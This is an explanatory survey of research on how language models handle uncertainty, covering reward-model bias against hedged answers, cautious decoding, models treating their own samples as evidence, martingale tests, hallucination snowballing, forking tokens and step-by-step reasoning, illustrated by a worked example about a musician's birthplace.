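Best-of-n selection, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) defines it, draws n answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces this preference to human raters, who tend to mark down expressions of uncertainty and to miss more factual errors in assertive text.

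Suppose the reward model always scores the plain version of an answer above the hedged one, and each sample has a 0.4 chance of containing a hedge. A hedged answer is then selected only if all n samples contain a hedge, which has probability 0.4ⁿ, or 2.6% for four samples and less than 0.1% for eight. Real reward models are less consistent and score other qualities too, and none of these papers counted the hedges that survive selection. A reward model that favoured appropriate hedges would instead raise the share of hedged answers.

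### Cautious Next Token Prediction

Wang and colleagues' own method spends extra computation where the model is unsure. Before each token, the software computes the entropy H of the next-token distribution and sets the number of trials:

N = max(1, min(10, ⌊10 × (H − 0.01) / (1.5 − 0.01)⌋))

If N is 1, the method samples a token as usual. Otherwise it samples N continuations, each running to the next punctuation mark, and keeps the one with the lowest perplexity. Perplexity is exp(−average log probability per token), so a low value means the model assigned high probability to the tokens on average.

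For Halme's birth year, H is 1.08 in natural logarithms, which gives seven trials. At T = 1, at least one trial contains 1961 in 97% of runs, and if the sentence ends there, the method selects 1961. With calibrated probabilities, the method is right on about 40% of such questions, compared with 34.5% for ordinary sampling. It also gives 1961 almost every time, so a user who repeats the question sees much less of the model's uncertainty. The final text doesn't record the number of trials or the rejected years.

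The effect on hedges is harder to predict because perplexity is an average over tokens. If the plain opening has probability 0.6, the hedged opening 0.4, 1961 its usual 0.40, and every other token is certain, "Halme was born in 1961." has six tokens and a perplexity of (0.6 × 0.4)^(−1/6), or 1.27. "I think Halme was born in 1961." has eight tokens and a perplexity of (0.4 × 0.4)^(−1/8), or 1.26. The hedged sentence has the lower perplexity because its extra words are predictable. If "Perhaps" replaces "I think", the hedged sentence has one token fewer and its perplexity rises to 1.30, higher than the plain sentence's.

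In the experiments, accuracy mostly improved. Llama 3.1 8B went from 79.4% with ordinary sampling to 81.6% on school mathematics, and from 41.5% to 47.1% on 200 harder problems, while generating about three times as many tokens. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the older Llama 2 7B gave true answers 84.8% of the time, up from 78.0% with sampling and 79.1% with greedy decoding. Its answers were informative 89.2% of the time, slightly more than the 88.0% with sampling. A noncommittal reply can be true without being informative, so the gain in true answers probably didn't come from dodging questions. Wang and colleagues didn't measure hedging or calibration in these tests.

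The paper also includes a proof that the method beats a single sample, but the proof assumes that a correct continuation always has the lowest perplexity of those drawn. For Halme, that assumption holds only if she really was born in 1961. The paper's own results show that likely text isn't always right. Using perplexity to choose among complete answers to the school problems gave 79.5% accuracy with five candidates, but only 76.1% with forty.

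### The case against fully deterministic decoding

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a single fixed output per prompt hides a model's uncertainty, alternative lines of reasoning and rare unsafe replies. They object to making bitwise determinism, in which every run produces the same output, the default goal. They would rather developers keep the distribution of outputs stable across runs, and the meaning stable when the wording changes. By their standard, a system that hedges in 40% of runs today should hedge in about 40% tomorrow.

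Thinking Machines, by contrast, treats unwanted variation between runs as a bug to fix. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because software with reproducible arithmetic can still sample at T = 1 with a recorded random seed. An engineer can replay any run exactly, or try a thousand seeds and find about 400 hedged answers. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repetition is valuable for debugging and audits. Their argument is strongest against judging a model by one greedy answer per prompt, which would make the model in the example appear never to hedge.

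Sampling helps someone less if they ask only once. In the example, they have a 60% chance of getting the plain answer, and if they do, the conversation continues from "Halme was born in 1961".

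## Why would a model treat its own guess as evidence?

People who write "Halme was born in 1961" usually have a reason for giving that year, such as having looked it up or heard it from her. A reader who doesn't know the year can therefore learn it from the sentence, and a language model in training will predict the rest of the document better by expecting it to fit 1961. When the model writes the same sentence, it may have given 1961 a 40% probability and picked it at random. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) argues that a model trained to predict people's text will, by default, draw the same conclusion from its own words as from theirs, and calls the resulting errors self-delusions.

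### An expert's choice and a random draw

The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box. A model learns from records of these games, which list the box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand. The expert opens box 1 in half of the records and box 2 in the other half, and always finds the prize.

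The model can predict these records as well as anyone could. It gives each box a probability of 0.5, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty. When the model has to choose a box itself, it draws box 1 at random, applies the same rule and again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is 0.5.

Real experts make mistakes, and a model usually has some information of its own. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to Halme having been born in Turku and 0.4 to Helsinki, and that biographers name the right city 95% of the time. A model that imitates biographers will write "Turku" with probability

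0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

If a biographer had written "Turku", Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, would raise the probability that she was born there to

(0.6 × 0.95) / 0.59 ≈ 0.97

If the model sampled the word itself, the right probability is still 60%, because sampling used only information the model already had. A model that doesn't distinguish the two cases goes from 60% to 97% because of its own guess. A second "Turku" in what looked like an independent source would raise that to 99.8%.

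### Conditioning and intervening

The update to 0.97 is called conditioning: the model takes the word as an observation and asks what probably led to it. The alternative is to treat the word as an intervention, something set from outside the process that normally produces it. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down by hand is not. In the notation of causal statistics, where do(a) means that somebody set a by hand, the two updates are

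conditioning: P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) × P(θ) / P(a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

Here a is the word or action, and θ is a hidden variable that the expert knew and the model does not. In the example, θ is Halme's real birthplace. It affects both what a biographer writes and which later claims about her are true, so a biographer's words are evidence about it. The factor P(a | θ) measures how strongly the word supports each possible birthplace, and intervening removes this factor.

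Ortega and colleagues apply this to a conversation in which a user supplies the first and third words and a model supplies the second. To estimate θ, the model should use the factors for the user's words and leave out the factor for its own. It should still use its own word as context when predicting the fourth, since grammar and topic depend on it.

They also simulated the effect over repeated choices. A player faces five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and the other four pay out 25% of the time. An expert who knows the best machine picks it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The model imitates this expert without knowing which machine is best.

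At the start, each machine has a probability of 0.2 of being the best. Suppose the model picks machine 3. If it conditions on that choice, the probability for machine 3 rises to 0.6 before any machine has paid out. If machine 3 then pays nothing, the probability falls only to 0.33, which is still higher than before the model chose it. If the model instead treats its choice as an intervention, the same failure lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.08.

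Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. With conditioning, the model got stuck playing mostly a bad machine in two of the three runs. With intervening, it tried more machines early on and was mainly playing the best one by the end of every run. These six runs illustrate the difference but are weak evidence of how often a language model would get stuck.

The size of the error depends on what else is in the model's context. If the user has pasted in an article that gives Halme's birthplace, θ is no longer hidden, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The error is largest when the transcript contains little outside information and the model cannot get more.

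### When conditioning does no harm

Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the delusion requires a hidden factor. When a model summarises a report that is already in the transcript, a human author would have worked from the same report, so the author's words would reflect no private knowledge for the model to wrongly infer from its own summary.

Fiction is different. If a model writing a bedtime story names the dragon Olga, it should be certain from then on that the dragon's name is Olga. An intervention changes beliefs about whatever it causes, and here writing the name makes it the dragon's name.

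Conditioning on earlier tokens also keeps a text consistent. A model that samples this way produces whole texts, over many runs, at the rates its own probabilities imply. About 59% of its biographies of Halme would have her born in Turku and 41% in Helsinki, and the childhood in each would match the birthplace. If the model ignored the first mention of the city when sampling a second, the two would disagree in 2 × 0.59 × 0.41, or 48%, of biographies.

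The 59% shows up only across many biographies, though. Conditioning on "Turku" is the right way to predict how a biographer's page would continue, but not to work out where Halme was born, which is what matters when the user asks how sure the model is or books a trip to see the house.

### Can training fix it?

Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching as a remedy. The model predicts what an expert would do next, then samples its own action, which is added to the record. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and training scores the model's prediction against that choice. Because the model's own actions don't reflect any expert knowledge, it learns not to treat them as evidence.

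The method needs an expert who knows the hidden facts and can respond to whatever the model does. A fixed collection of human text can't serve as that expert. If the model draws "Helsinki" where the biographer wrote "Turku", the rest of the biographer's page no longer fits what the model wrote.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied a simpler fix, training the model further on its own output. In their example, a model guesses that a research paper's author is called Maxwell, then treats the name in its text as evidence that Maxwell is the author. They argue that a larger model or more human text wouldn't help, because the model is already right about human text. Training on its own output can help because wrong guesses there lead to failures the model can learn from.

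Douglas and colleagues tested this on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and five varied at random. They trained a small model on games played by experts who knew the full code and never had to try a switch twice. When the model played by itself, it had to guess the five random settings, but it still predicted that the lock would open. They measured this error as the divergence between the predicted and true chances of success, where zero means no error. Training the model on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures, cut the divergence from 1.39 to 0.18. The model solved about as many padlocks as before (17% compared with 16%), so its predictions had become more realistic even though its guesses were no better.

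Reinforcement learning also trains commercial assistants on their own output, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that it may reduce these delusions, but they tested only small models on games. The padlock gave clear feedback on every attempt, whereas a model whose reward never depended on Halme's birthplace would learn little about its guesses on such questions. A model would also have to recognise its own words to discount them, which some post-trained models can do to a degree.

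### The martingale property

Researchers often check whether a model updates its beliefs sensibly by testing for the martingale property. A series of beliefs has this property if the expected later belief equals the present one:

E[later belief | everything known now] = present belief

New evidence can raise or lower someone's confidence in a belief, but the average change they expect should be zero. Someone who is 60% sure today but expects, on average, to be 70% sure tomorrow should already be 70% sure.

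For example, a forecaster who starts with no view of a coin's bias and sees one head and one tail gives heads a probability of 0.5. The forecaster then makes up a third toss by drawing from that forecast and treats it as real. An imaginary head raises the probability of heads to 0.6, and an imaginary tail lowers it to 0.4. The average is still 0.5, so the forecaster passes the test, even though the imaginary toss changed the forecast without adding any information.

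The model that guesses Halme's birthplace passes too. After writing "Turku" it gives Turku a probability of 0.966, and after writing "Helsinki" it gives Turku 0.073. The average is

0.59 × 0.966 + 0.41 × 0.073 = 0.60

which is exactly where it started. But suppose it answers 1,000 questions of this kind, with well-calibrated starting probabilities. It picks the likelier answer about 590 times and is right in 354 of them, and picks the less likely one 410 times and is right in 164. That makes 518 correct answers, or 52%, while its average confidence in the answers it gave is 95%.

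The test misses this because it compares a model's beliefs only with one another, not with the facts. It can show that a model's beliefs are incoherent, but a model may pass while treating its own guesses as evidence.

### Tests on real models

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran a version of the coin test on six models, including Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They showed each model 50 tosses, let it generate more, and checked whether the average of the generated tosses drifted. When the models generated 25 tosses, most stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian forecaster, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100, more of them drifted out of range. When the researchers used numbers drawn from a bell curve instead of coin tosses, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even over short sequences.

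Falck and colleagues call this "introspective hallucination" because a model changes its predictions, on average, merely by questioning itself. They give the example of a drug trial in which a company has results for 50 patients and asks a model to fill in the other 50. If the model's predictions drift as it generates these results, the invented data could change the decision on whether to continue the trial.

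In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models fail such tests but argue that the failures can have little effect on accuracy. They gave Qwen2.5 models 256 symbols and compared their next predictions with those of an ideal Bayesian forecaster. With two possible symbols, the 7B model's loss exceeded the ideal forecaster's by 0.020 bits per prediction and the 14B model's by 0.011, where a fair coin toss carries one bit. But the researchers supplied these symbols, and a model that learns very well from real data can still go wrong when it treats its own draws as data.

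The same distinction applies to newer and stronger models. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify made-up proteins from a series of measurements, and compared the models' probabilities with the correct ones in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly in the simpler cases, and came close in the harder ones when they could run code. But the 97% for Turku also comes from applying Bayes' rule correctly. The mistake is in what the model counts as evidence, so better arithmetic won't remove it. A reasoning model might notice that it had guessed, but Filbry and colleagues tested updating on outside evidence, not on the model's own guesses.

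Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same question repeatedly in one transcript, with each answer left in the context for the next, and recorded the probability of each option each time. In their main example, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

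They found two ways to reduce the drift. One is to begin the transcript with a few seed answers that the model gave to the same question in separate runs. For Halme's birth year, these might be 1961, 1962, 1961, 1963 and 1962, which show some of the spread that a single "1961" leaves out. The other is to train the model so that its early predictions match the average of its later ones.

Stable beliefs were not always better calibrated. On one set of common-sense questions, adding five seed answers raised Llama's accuracy under repeated answering from 50% to 78%, matching its accuracy when asked directly, but also raised its calibration error from 0.127 to 0.197. Combining training with five seeds lowered the error to 0.067, below the 0.107 for direct questions. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound beliefs but doesn't guarantee calibration.

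### Do beliefs harden during reasoning?

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for predictable changes of belief as models reasoned in words. A second model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated from 0 to 1 how strongly it supported a claim at each step. He and colleagues then fitted a line to the changes:

change in belief = β₁ × earlier belief + β₀

The Martingale Score is β₁, and it should be zero. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, so a model's first leaning predicts which way it will move. At a score of 0.10, a belief that starts at 0.8 moves up an average of 0.06 more per step than one that starts at 0.2.

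They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, with three kinds of prompt and three kinds of question. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations that used step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts of real events, 0.086 on decisions about whether to accept research papers, and 0.103 on contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView. A prompt that encouraged critical thinking made little difference overall. On forecasts, where the answers later became known, setups with scores further from zero tended to produce less accurate predictions.

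Random errors in the ratings can't easily explain the positive scores. If GPT-4o rates an early belief too high, the next rating will probably be lower, which pushes the score below zero. A systematic error could explain them, for example if GPT-4o rates cautious opening sentences as closer to 0.5 than the model's real confidence is. A model whose answer is effectively fixed from the start, but only gradually revealed, would also get a positive score, even if its own words had no effect on its belief.

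The model in the Turku example would score zero, because the upward and downward changes in its beliefs balance out. So the positive scores are evidence of a bias beyond the one Ortega and colleagues describe, and a score of zero wouldn't rule out the bias they describe.

### Putting an answer back in the prompt

In iterative prompting, a researcher puts a possible answer into the prompt, asks the question again and checks whether that answer has become more likely. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a test of this kind in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* to tell whether a model is unsure because it lacks a fact or because many continuations are equally good. They expected the model to copy a suggested answer in the first case and ignore it in the second.

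Ahdritz and colleagues first trained a small model on artificial questions. Some had a fixed answer that the model could in principle memorise, and others got a new random answer every time. A marker at the start of each question showed which kind it was. When the researchers put an answer in the prompt, the model raised its probability for that answer if the question was the fixed kind, whether or not the answer was correct. For questions with random answers, its probabilities hardly moved.

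For real text, the researchers took the model's most likely next tokens and built a separate prompt for each. The prompt contained the original text with the token added, then a marker for the start of a new document, then the original text again. Using LLaMA 7B as the small model, they measured how concentrated the new prediction became and used this to guess whether a much larger model would be confident at the same point. If it would be, the small model was probably missing something knowable. The method had an AUROC of about 0.7, compared with about 0.55 for the small model's original entropy. It failed on the older Pythia models, with an AUROC of about 0.54.

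Without the marker between documents, LLaMA's AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.56. Ahdritz and colleagues included the marker to make the suggested token, which was one of the model's own guesses, look like information from a separate document. This fits the argument about expert text, since the model responded most selectively when its guess looked like somebody else's statement.

Language models also tend to copy text already in the transcript, which could also explain why an answer becomes more probable after it is repeated. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) tracked models stuck repeating the same sequence. When examples in the prompt had set off the loop, the model began with low confidence in the repeated tokens and grew more confident over the first ten cycles, though no new source had supported the text. A higher probability for "Turku" the second time the question is asked could therefore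 come from copying, from treating the word as an expert's, or from both. To separate these causes, a researcher can keep the answer the same and change only who appears to have given it.

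## How does one guess affect the rest of the same answer?

A biography that puts Halme's birth in 1961 will probably also mention her age. If she won a competition in 1985, the model will write that she turned 24 that year, which will be wrong if the birth year is wrong. Snowballing is when an early error leads a model to make further errors that support it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested for it with questions that models tend to answer before working anything out.

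### Answering first and explaining afterwards

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions in the first set are about whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and it always is. Those in the second are about whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and none did. Each question in the third lists twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and is about whether a traveller can get from one city to another, which is never possible. A model that answers wrongly has to support its answer with a false claim about a factor, senator or flight, which the researchers can check.

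ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) began 98% of its replies with "Yes" or "No", and GPT-4 began 96% of its replies that way. These models do a limited amount of computation before each token, and theoretical results suggest that one step isn't enough to solve the number and flight problems when they are large. The first word was therefore often a guess, and ChatGPT got only 39.9% of the questions right and GPT-4 only 16.6%.

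When asked whether 9677 is prime, for example, GPT-4 said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.) Asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly said no. When the researchers presented each model's false claims alone in a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues' 2024 conference version adds the open model LLaMA2-70B-chat, which rejected 94%. They conclude that the models made these errors to stay consistent with their first word, rather than from a lack of knowledge. However, every claim in this check was false, so a general tendency to answer "No" would also have produced a high rejection rate.

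Snowballing happens even without random sampling. The main experiments used greedy decoding, and error rates were about as high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9. Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the errors.

Later models made the same mistakes when they had to answer first. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) gave the three question sets to 14 models and told them to begin with yes or no. GPT-4 was wrong on 86% of the questions and Llama 3 70B on 87% of those it answered. RedPajama 3B had the lowest error rate, 39%, although it was one of the weakest models on most of the other tasks. These scores are a poor guide to ability because every question in a set has the same right answer, and a model can do well by favouring that answer. Ravichander and colleagues also examined false claims about where senators studied. For the Llama models, the correct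 college was often in a public collection of web text that probably resembles their training data, so missing information doesn't explain all of these errors.

In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) asked newer models whether a chain of citations connects two scientific papers, a problem similar to the flight problem but much larger. When the chain ran through 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than chance, mostly because they answered "no" whether or not a chain existed. Allowing more reasoning didn't reliably help. Unlike GPT-4, which had invented routes, these models mostly missed real ones, which they could do without making up evidence. Tran and Saparov neither made the models answer first nor checked their explanations, so their results don't show whether these models snowball.

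Consistency may not be the only cause of snowballing. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that earlier words can also strengthen the model's associations with a wrong continuation. In the open model OLMo 7B, adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" to a description of a singer made "Elton John" a more likely continuation. Elton John wrote songs for the film, but the added sentence gives no reason to think he is the singer.

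### Forking tokens

A model can commit to an answer at the first word or later. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-3.5's answers for forking tokens, single tokens that largely determine how an answer ends.

They first generated one answer greedily. At each position in that answer, they took every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten tokens, and generated 30 new continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. They weighted these answers by probability to get the distribution of final answers at that position. A sharp change in this distribution from one position to the next marks a forking token.

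Suppose a user asks how old Halme turned in 1985, and the model writes her birth year before giving her age. Of the continuations sampled from just before the year, 40% end with 24, 35% with 23 and 25% with 22. Nearly all of those sampled from just after "1961" end with 24. The model's probability for the token "24" is then close to 1, so measuring token-level confidence at the final answer will show almost no uncertainty.

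GPT-3.5 did something similar when a question required it to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. For the first 33 tokens of its answer, continuations most often ended with Robin Tunney, who is correct. Greedy decoding then picked "Mia", and nearly all continuations after that ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. The model's confidence would be about 40% or about 100%, depending on where in the answer a researcher measured it.

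Some forking tokens look trivial. In one mathematics problem, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if an opening bracket followed "weekly consumption" and $504 if the word "by" did. The share of answers with at least one sudden change was:

| Task | Answers with a sudden change |
|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 0% |
| Writing a story with a choice of two endings | 7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% |
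| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 30% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |

Each percentage comes from only about 30 questions, because analysing one answer took around a million tokens. Bigelow and colleagues also weighted each sampled continuation by its own probability, so a few very likely continuations can dominate a batch of 30, and some of the apparent forks may be noise.

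### Do errors spread through a long answer?

A wrong birth year forces a wrong age, but it has little bearing on who taught Halme the cello. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested how far errors spread in biographies by GPT-4o. Wikipedia or a web search supported 94.5% of the facts when they asked for 100 words and 90.5% when they asked for 500.

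To see whether early errors caused the decline, the researchers changed details in the first sentence and let the model continue. In one biography, they moved Harrison Ford's birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The changes cut the first sentence's accuracy from 97.1% to 83.0%. Accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, and rose from 90.8% to 91.2% across everything after the first, so the planted errors had almost no effect on the accuracy of later facts.

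Zhao and colleagues found more support for another explanation, which they call facts exhaustion, in which a model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to fill the remaining space with weaker ones. They had models write either 400 words on one part of a person's life or 200 words on each of two parts. For early life and career, splitting the words between the two topics raised accuracy from 86.0% to 88.3%, and the other pairs of topics gave similar gains.

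These results are compatible with the earlier study. In Zhang and colleagues' questions, every sentence of the explanation has to support the first word, whereas most of a biography doesn't depend on the exact birth date. GPT-4o may also have known the real date and ignored the planted one. A stronger test would be to plant an error that many later facts depend on, such as the wrong profession.

### The gap to a stronger model

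Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that snowballing gets worse as models grow. The study compares a model with an oracle, which here means a stronger language model that reads the same text. For each candidate token x, the disagreement between them is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

where p_M is the model's probability and p_O is the oracle's. A positive δ means that the model considers the token more likely than the oracle does. Averaged over the model's own distribution, the squared disagreement splits into two parts:

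E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

The average disagreement, E[δ], is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Chakrabarti calls it bias. The variance, called risk, measures how much the disagreement varies across candidate tokens.

Suppose the oracle gives Halme's three possible years probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, while the model gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. In natural logarithms, the disagreements are −0.69 for 1961, 0.85 for 1962 and 1.61 for 1963. Their weighted average is 0.42, so the squared bias is 0.18. The risk is 0.91, more than four-fifths of the total of 1.09. If the oracle's probabilities had matched the model's, bias and risk would both be zero but the model's entropy would still be 1.08, so entropy alone doesn't determine the risk.

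Chakrabarti goes further and states that no component of the risk is visible to the model. That is too strong. The variance of a difference expands to

Var[δ] = Var[log p_M] + Var[log p_O] − 2 Cov[log p_M, log p_O]

and the model's probabilities are enough to calculate the first term, although in the example it is only 0.03. The model's hidden states could also contain signs of risk that its next-token probabilities don't show.

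Bias and risk also depend on the choice of oracle. Both measures are close to zero if the model and the oracle assign the same high probability to the same false birth year. Chakrabarti mostly compared open Qwen3 models with larger Qwen3 models, which probably make some of the same mistakes.

### What changes after a fabrication?

Chakrabarti had a Claude model with web search check each claim in long answers, and counted unsupported claims as fabrications. Entropy, bias and risk jumped at the first fabrication in an answer. In Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the extra entropy fell by half in 0.2 to 0.9 tokens. Bias took 2.5 to 3.1 tokens to halve, and the square root of the risk took 3.4 to 4.6. After a wrong year, the next few tokens may be easy for the model to predict even though its predictions still differ from a stronger model's.

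Five tokens is shorter than most claims, so this delay alone can't explain errors several sentences later. Entropy also didn't return fully to normal. In the smallest model it settled at 1.46, up from 1.01 before the fabrication, while the square root of the risk returned to its starting value of 1.59. When the oracle was DeepSeek-V3, which comes from a different developer, entropy still fell fastest, but bias and risk took only about 1.7 and 1.5 tokens on average to fall.

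Chakrabarti calls a stretch of text precarious if bias and entropy are low but risk is high. In the 14-billion-parameter model, precarious tokens were 69% more common between two consecutive fabrications than between a fabrication and a supported claim. They were 15% more common in the 8-billion-parameter model and 4% less common in the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

### Fewer errors but a higher ratio

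Chakrabarti also measured how often a claim was fabricated depending on whether the previous claim was. Because some topics are unfamiliar to a model, the main comparison leaves out answers whose claims were all supported or all fabricated. The last column in the table below is calculated from the column before it, assuming that each claim depends only on the previous claim.

| Qwen3 model | Fabrication rate after a supported claim | Fabrication rate after a fabrication | Ratio | Average run of fabrications |
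|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 5.0 claims |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 3.1 claims |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 2.5 claims |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 2.0 claims |

Chakrabarti bases the claim that larger models snowball faster on the ratio, which rises with model size. But at every size from 1.7B upwards, a fabrication raises the next claim's fabrication rate by about 20 percentage points. The ratio grows because the starting rate falls, and 20 points is a larger increase relative to 29% than to 48%. The largest model in the table fabricates less whether or not its previous claim was fabricated, and its runs of fabrications are the shortest.

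By the same arithmetic, these ratios are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that an error in GPT-4o's biographies was only weakly correlated with an error in the next fact. The correlation was about 0.1. For a series of right and wrong claims, the correlation roughly equals the error rate after a wrong claim minus the error rate after a right one. If 9% of facts are wrong overall, the error rate would be about 8% after a correct fact and 18% after a wrong one, a ratio of 2.2.

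Chakrabarti's results on answer length have a similar pattern. On one set of prompts, the fabrication rate of Qwen3 0.6B rose by 14% from the start of an answer to the end, while that of the 32-billion-parameter version rose by 153%. But the small model started at 63% and the large one at 11%, so the large one was still much more reliable at the end, with a rate of roughly 28% compared with 72%. Facts exhaustion could also explain the decline, since a model that starts with many solid facts has more accuracy to lose when they run out.

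Some of the clustering probably comes from differences in difficulty within an answer. Suppose half of a biography covers Halme's well-documented career, where 10% of claims are wrong, and half covers her childhood, where 50% are. Even if no error affects any other, an error suggests that the text is in the childhood half, so the next claim is wrong 43% of the time after an error and 24% of the time after a correct claim. That ratio, 1.78, is higher than any in the table. Leaving out answers that are entirely right or entirely wrong doesn't remove this effect.

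The table covers models up to 8 billion parameters. A smaller test, with 32 prompts and greedy decoding, went up to 14 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, the ratios were 1.43, 2.05, 2.14, 1.66 and 1.79. The errors clustered even without random sampling, but the ratio didn't rise steadily with model size. All the models answered without a separate reasoning stage, and none was close to the strongest systems of late 2026.

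### Semantic entropy after a commitment

Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, and it should be high when a model is guessing. Chakrabarti found that it was 28% to 34% lower for fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than for the first in a run. These later fabrications were also nearly four times as common as first ones (10,900 compared with 2,858).

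For each claim, Chakrabarti sorted 25 new answers to the original prompt by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. If the original biography says Halme was born in 1961, and ten new biographies give that year while fifteen give others, the entropy over these groups is 0.67. Suppose the original then says that she studied with Aino Virta, an invented teacher. If none of the new biographies mentions her teachers, all 25 count as neutral and the entropy is zero. A low score can therefore mean that the new answers never discussed the claim, even if the model was guessing. Follow-on claims may often be details that the new answers don't mention, which would explain at least part of the drop.

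Sampling from the middle of the answer has a different weakness, because it can miss an error that follows from an earlier guess. If 25 samples continue from just after "1961", nearly all will give Halme's age in 1985 as 24. Samples that start before the year would give three different ages. To catch such an error, a detector needs to sample from a point before the guess. For an unrelated detail such as the teacher's name, asking "Who taught Halme?" several times, each in a fresh conversation, would be a better test than generating more biographies.

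### Does reducing the risk prevent errors?

Chakrabarti also tried to show that risk causes later fabrications. The oracle ran alongside the model. Where the model gave an unusually low probability to the oracle's preferred token, the software changed the model's probabilities for two tokens to reduce the variance of δ without changing its average.

In the Halme example, cutting the variance by a quarter changes the probabilities of 1961, 1962 and 1963 from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to about 0.34, 0.54 and 0.12. The oracle's least likely year, 1963, loses half its probability. Its most likely year, 1961, also becomes slightly less likely, so the method doesn't simply copy the oracle's answer.

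Across six models from three families, the method cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. For Qwen3 14B, for example, the share fell from 21.9% to 8.8%. The answers stayed about the same length, and the number of claims changed by less than 10%. Increasing the variance didn't help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that the benefit came from the direction of the change, not from disturbing the text at random.

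The method still depends on a stronger model, the oracle. It can make an invented name less likely because the oracle gives that name a low probability, which an ordinary model running alone couldn't do. Chakrabarti also chose the best settings for each model after seeing the results, and some models had only about 20 starting answers. The paper therefore describes the reductions as an upper limit on what this kind of control can achieve.

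A second experiment changed only the text between two consecutive fabrications and prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones. Chakrabarti had selected answers in which the second claim was already a fabrication, so a new draw could only match that result or improve on it. In the earlier data, Qwen3 8B followed a fabrication with a supported claim about half the time without the intervention, and the intervention prevented 33% to 39% of its second fabrications. Chakrabarti didn't include a group that drew again with unchanged probabilities, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a lower risk of fabrication from that of a second try.

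## Does step-by-step reasoning preserve doubt?

Reasoning models write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. They can use it to compare possible answers and state doubts, which can then influence the tokens they generate later. But they can also make a guess long before the final answer, and the probability of that answer may not reflect that it depends on a guess.

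### Two paths to two certain answers

Suppose the model is again 60% sure that Halme was born in Turku and 40% sure that she was born in Helsinki, but this time it reasons before answering. In 60% of runs it writes that her first teacher worked in Turku, so she probably grew up there. In the other 40% it writes that she went to school in Helsinki. The answer "Turku" has a probability of 0.98 after the first line of reasoning, and "Helsinki" has a probability of 0.97 after the second. Either answer looks nearly certain, although another run could easily produce the other city.

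The 0.98 measures how well "Turku" agrees with the reasoning that the model has just written. It leaves out the chance that the model would have written different reasoning. To recover the model's overall confidence, one has to add up over all the paths it could have taken:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z), summed over every path z

Here x is the question, z is a reasoning path and y is an answer. For Turku, the sum is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.60.

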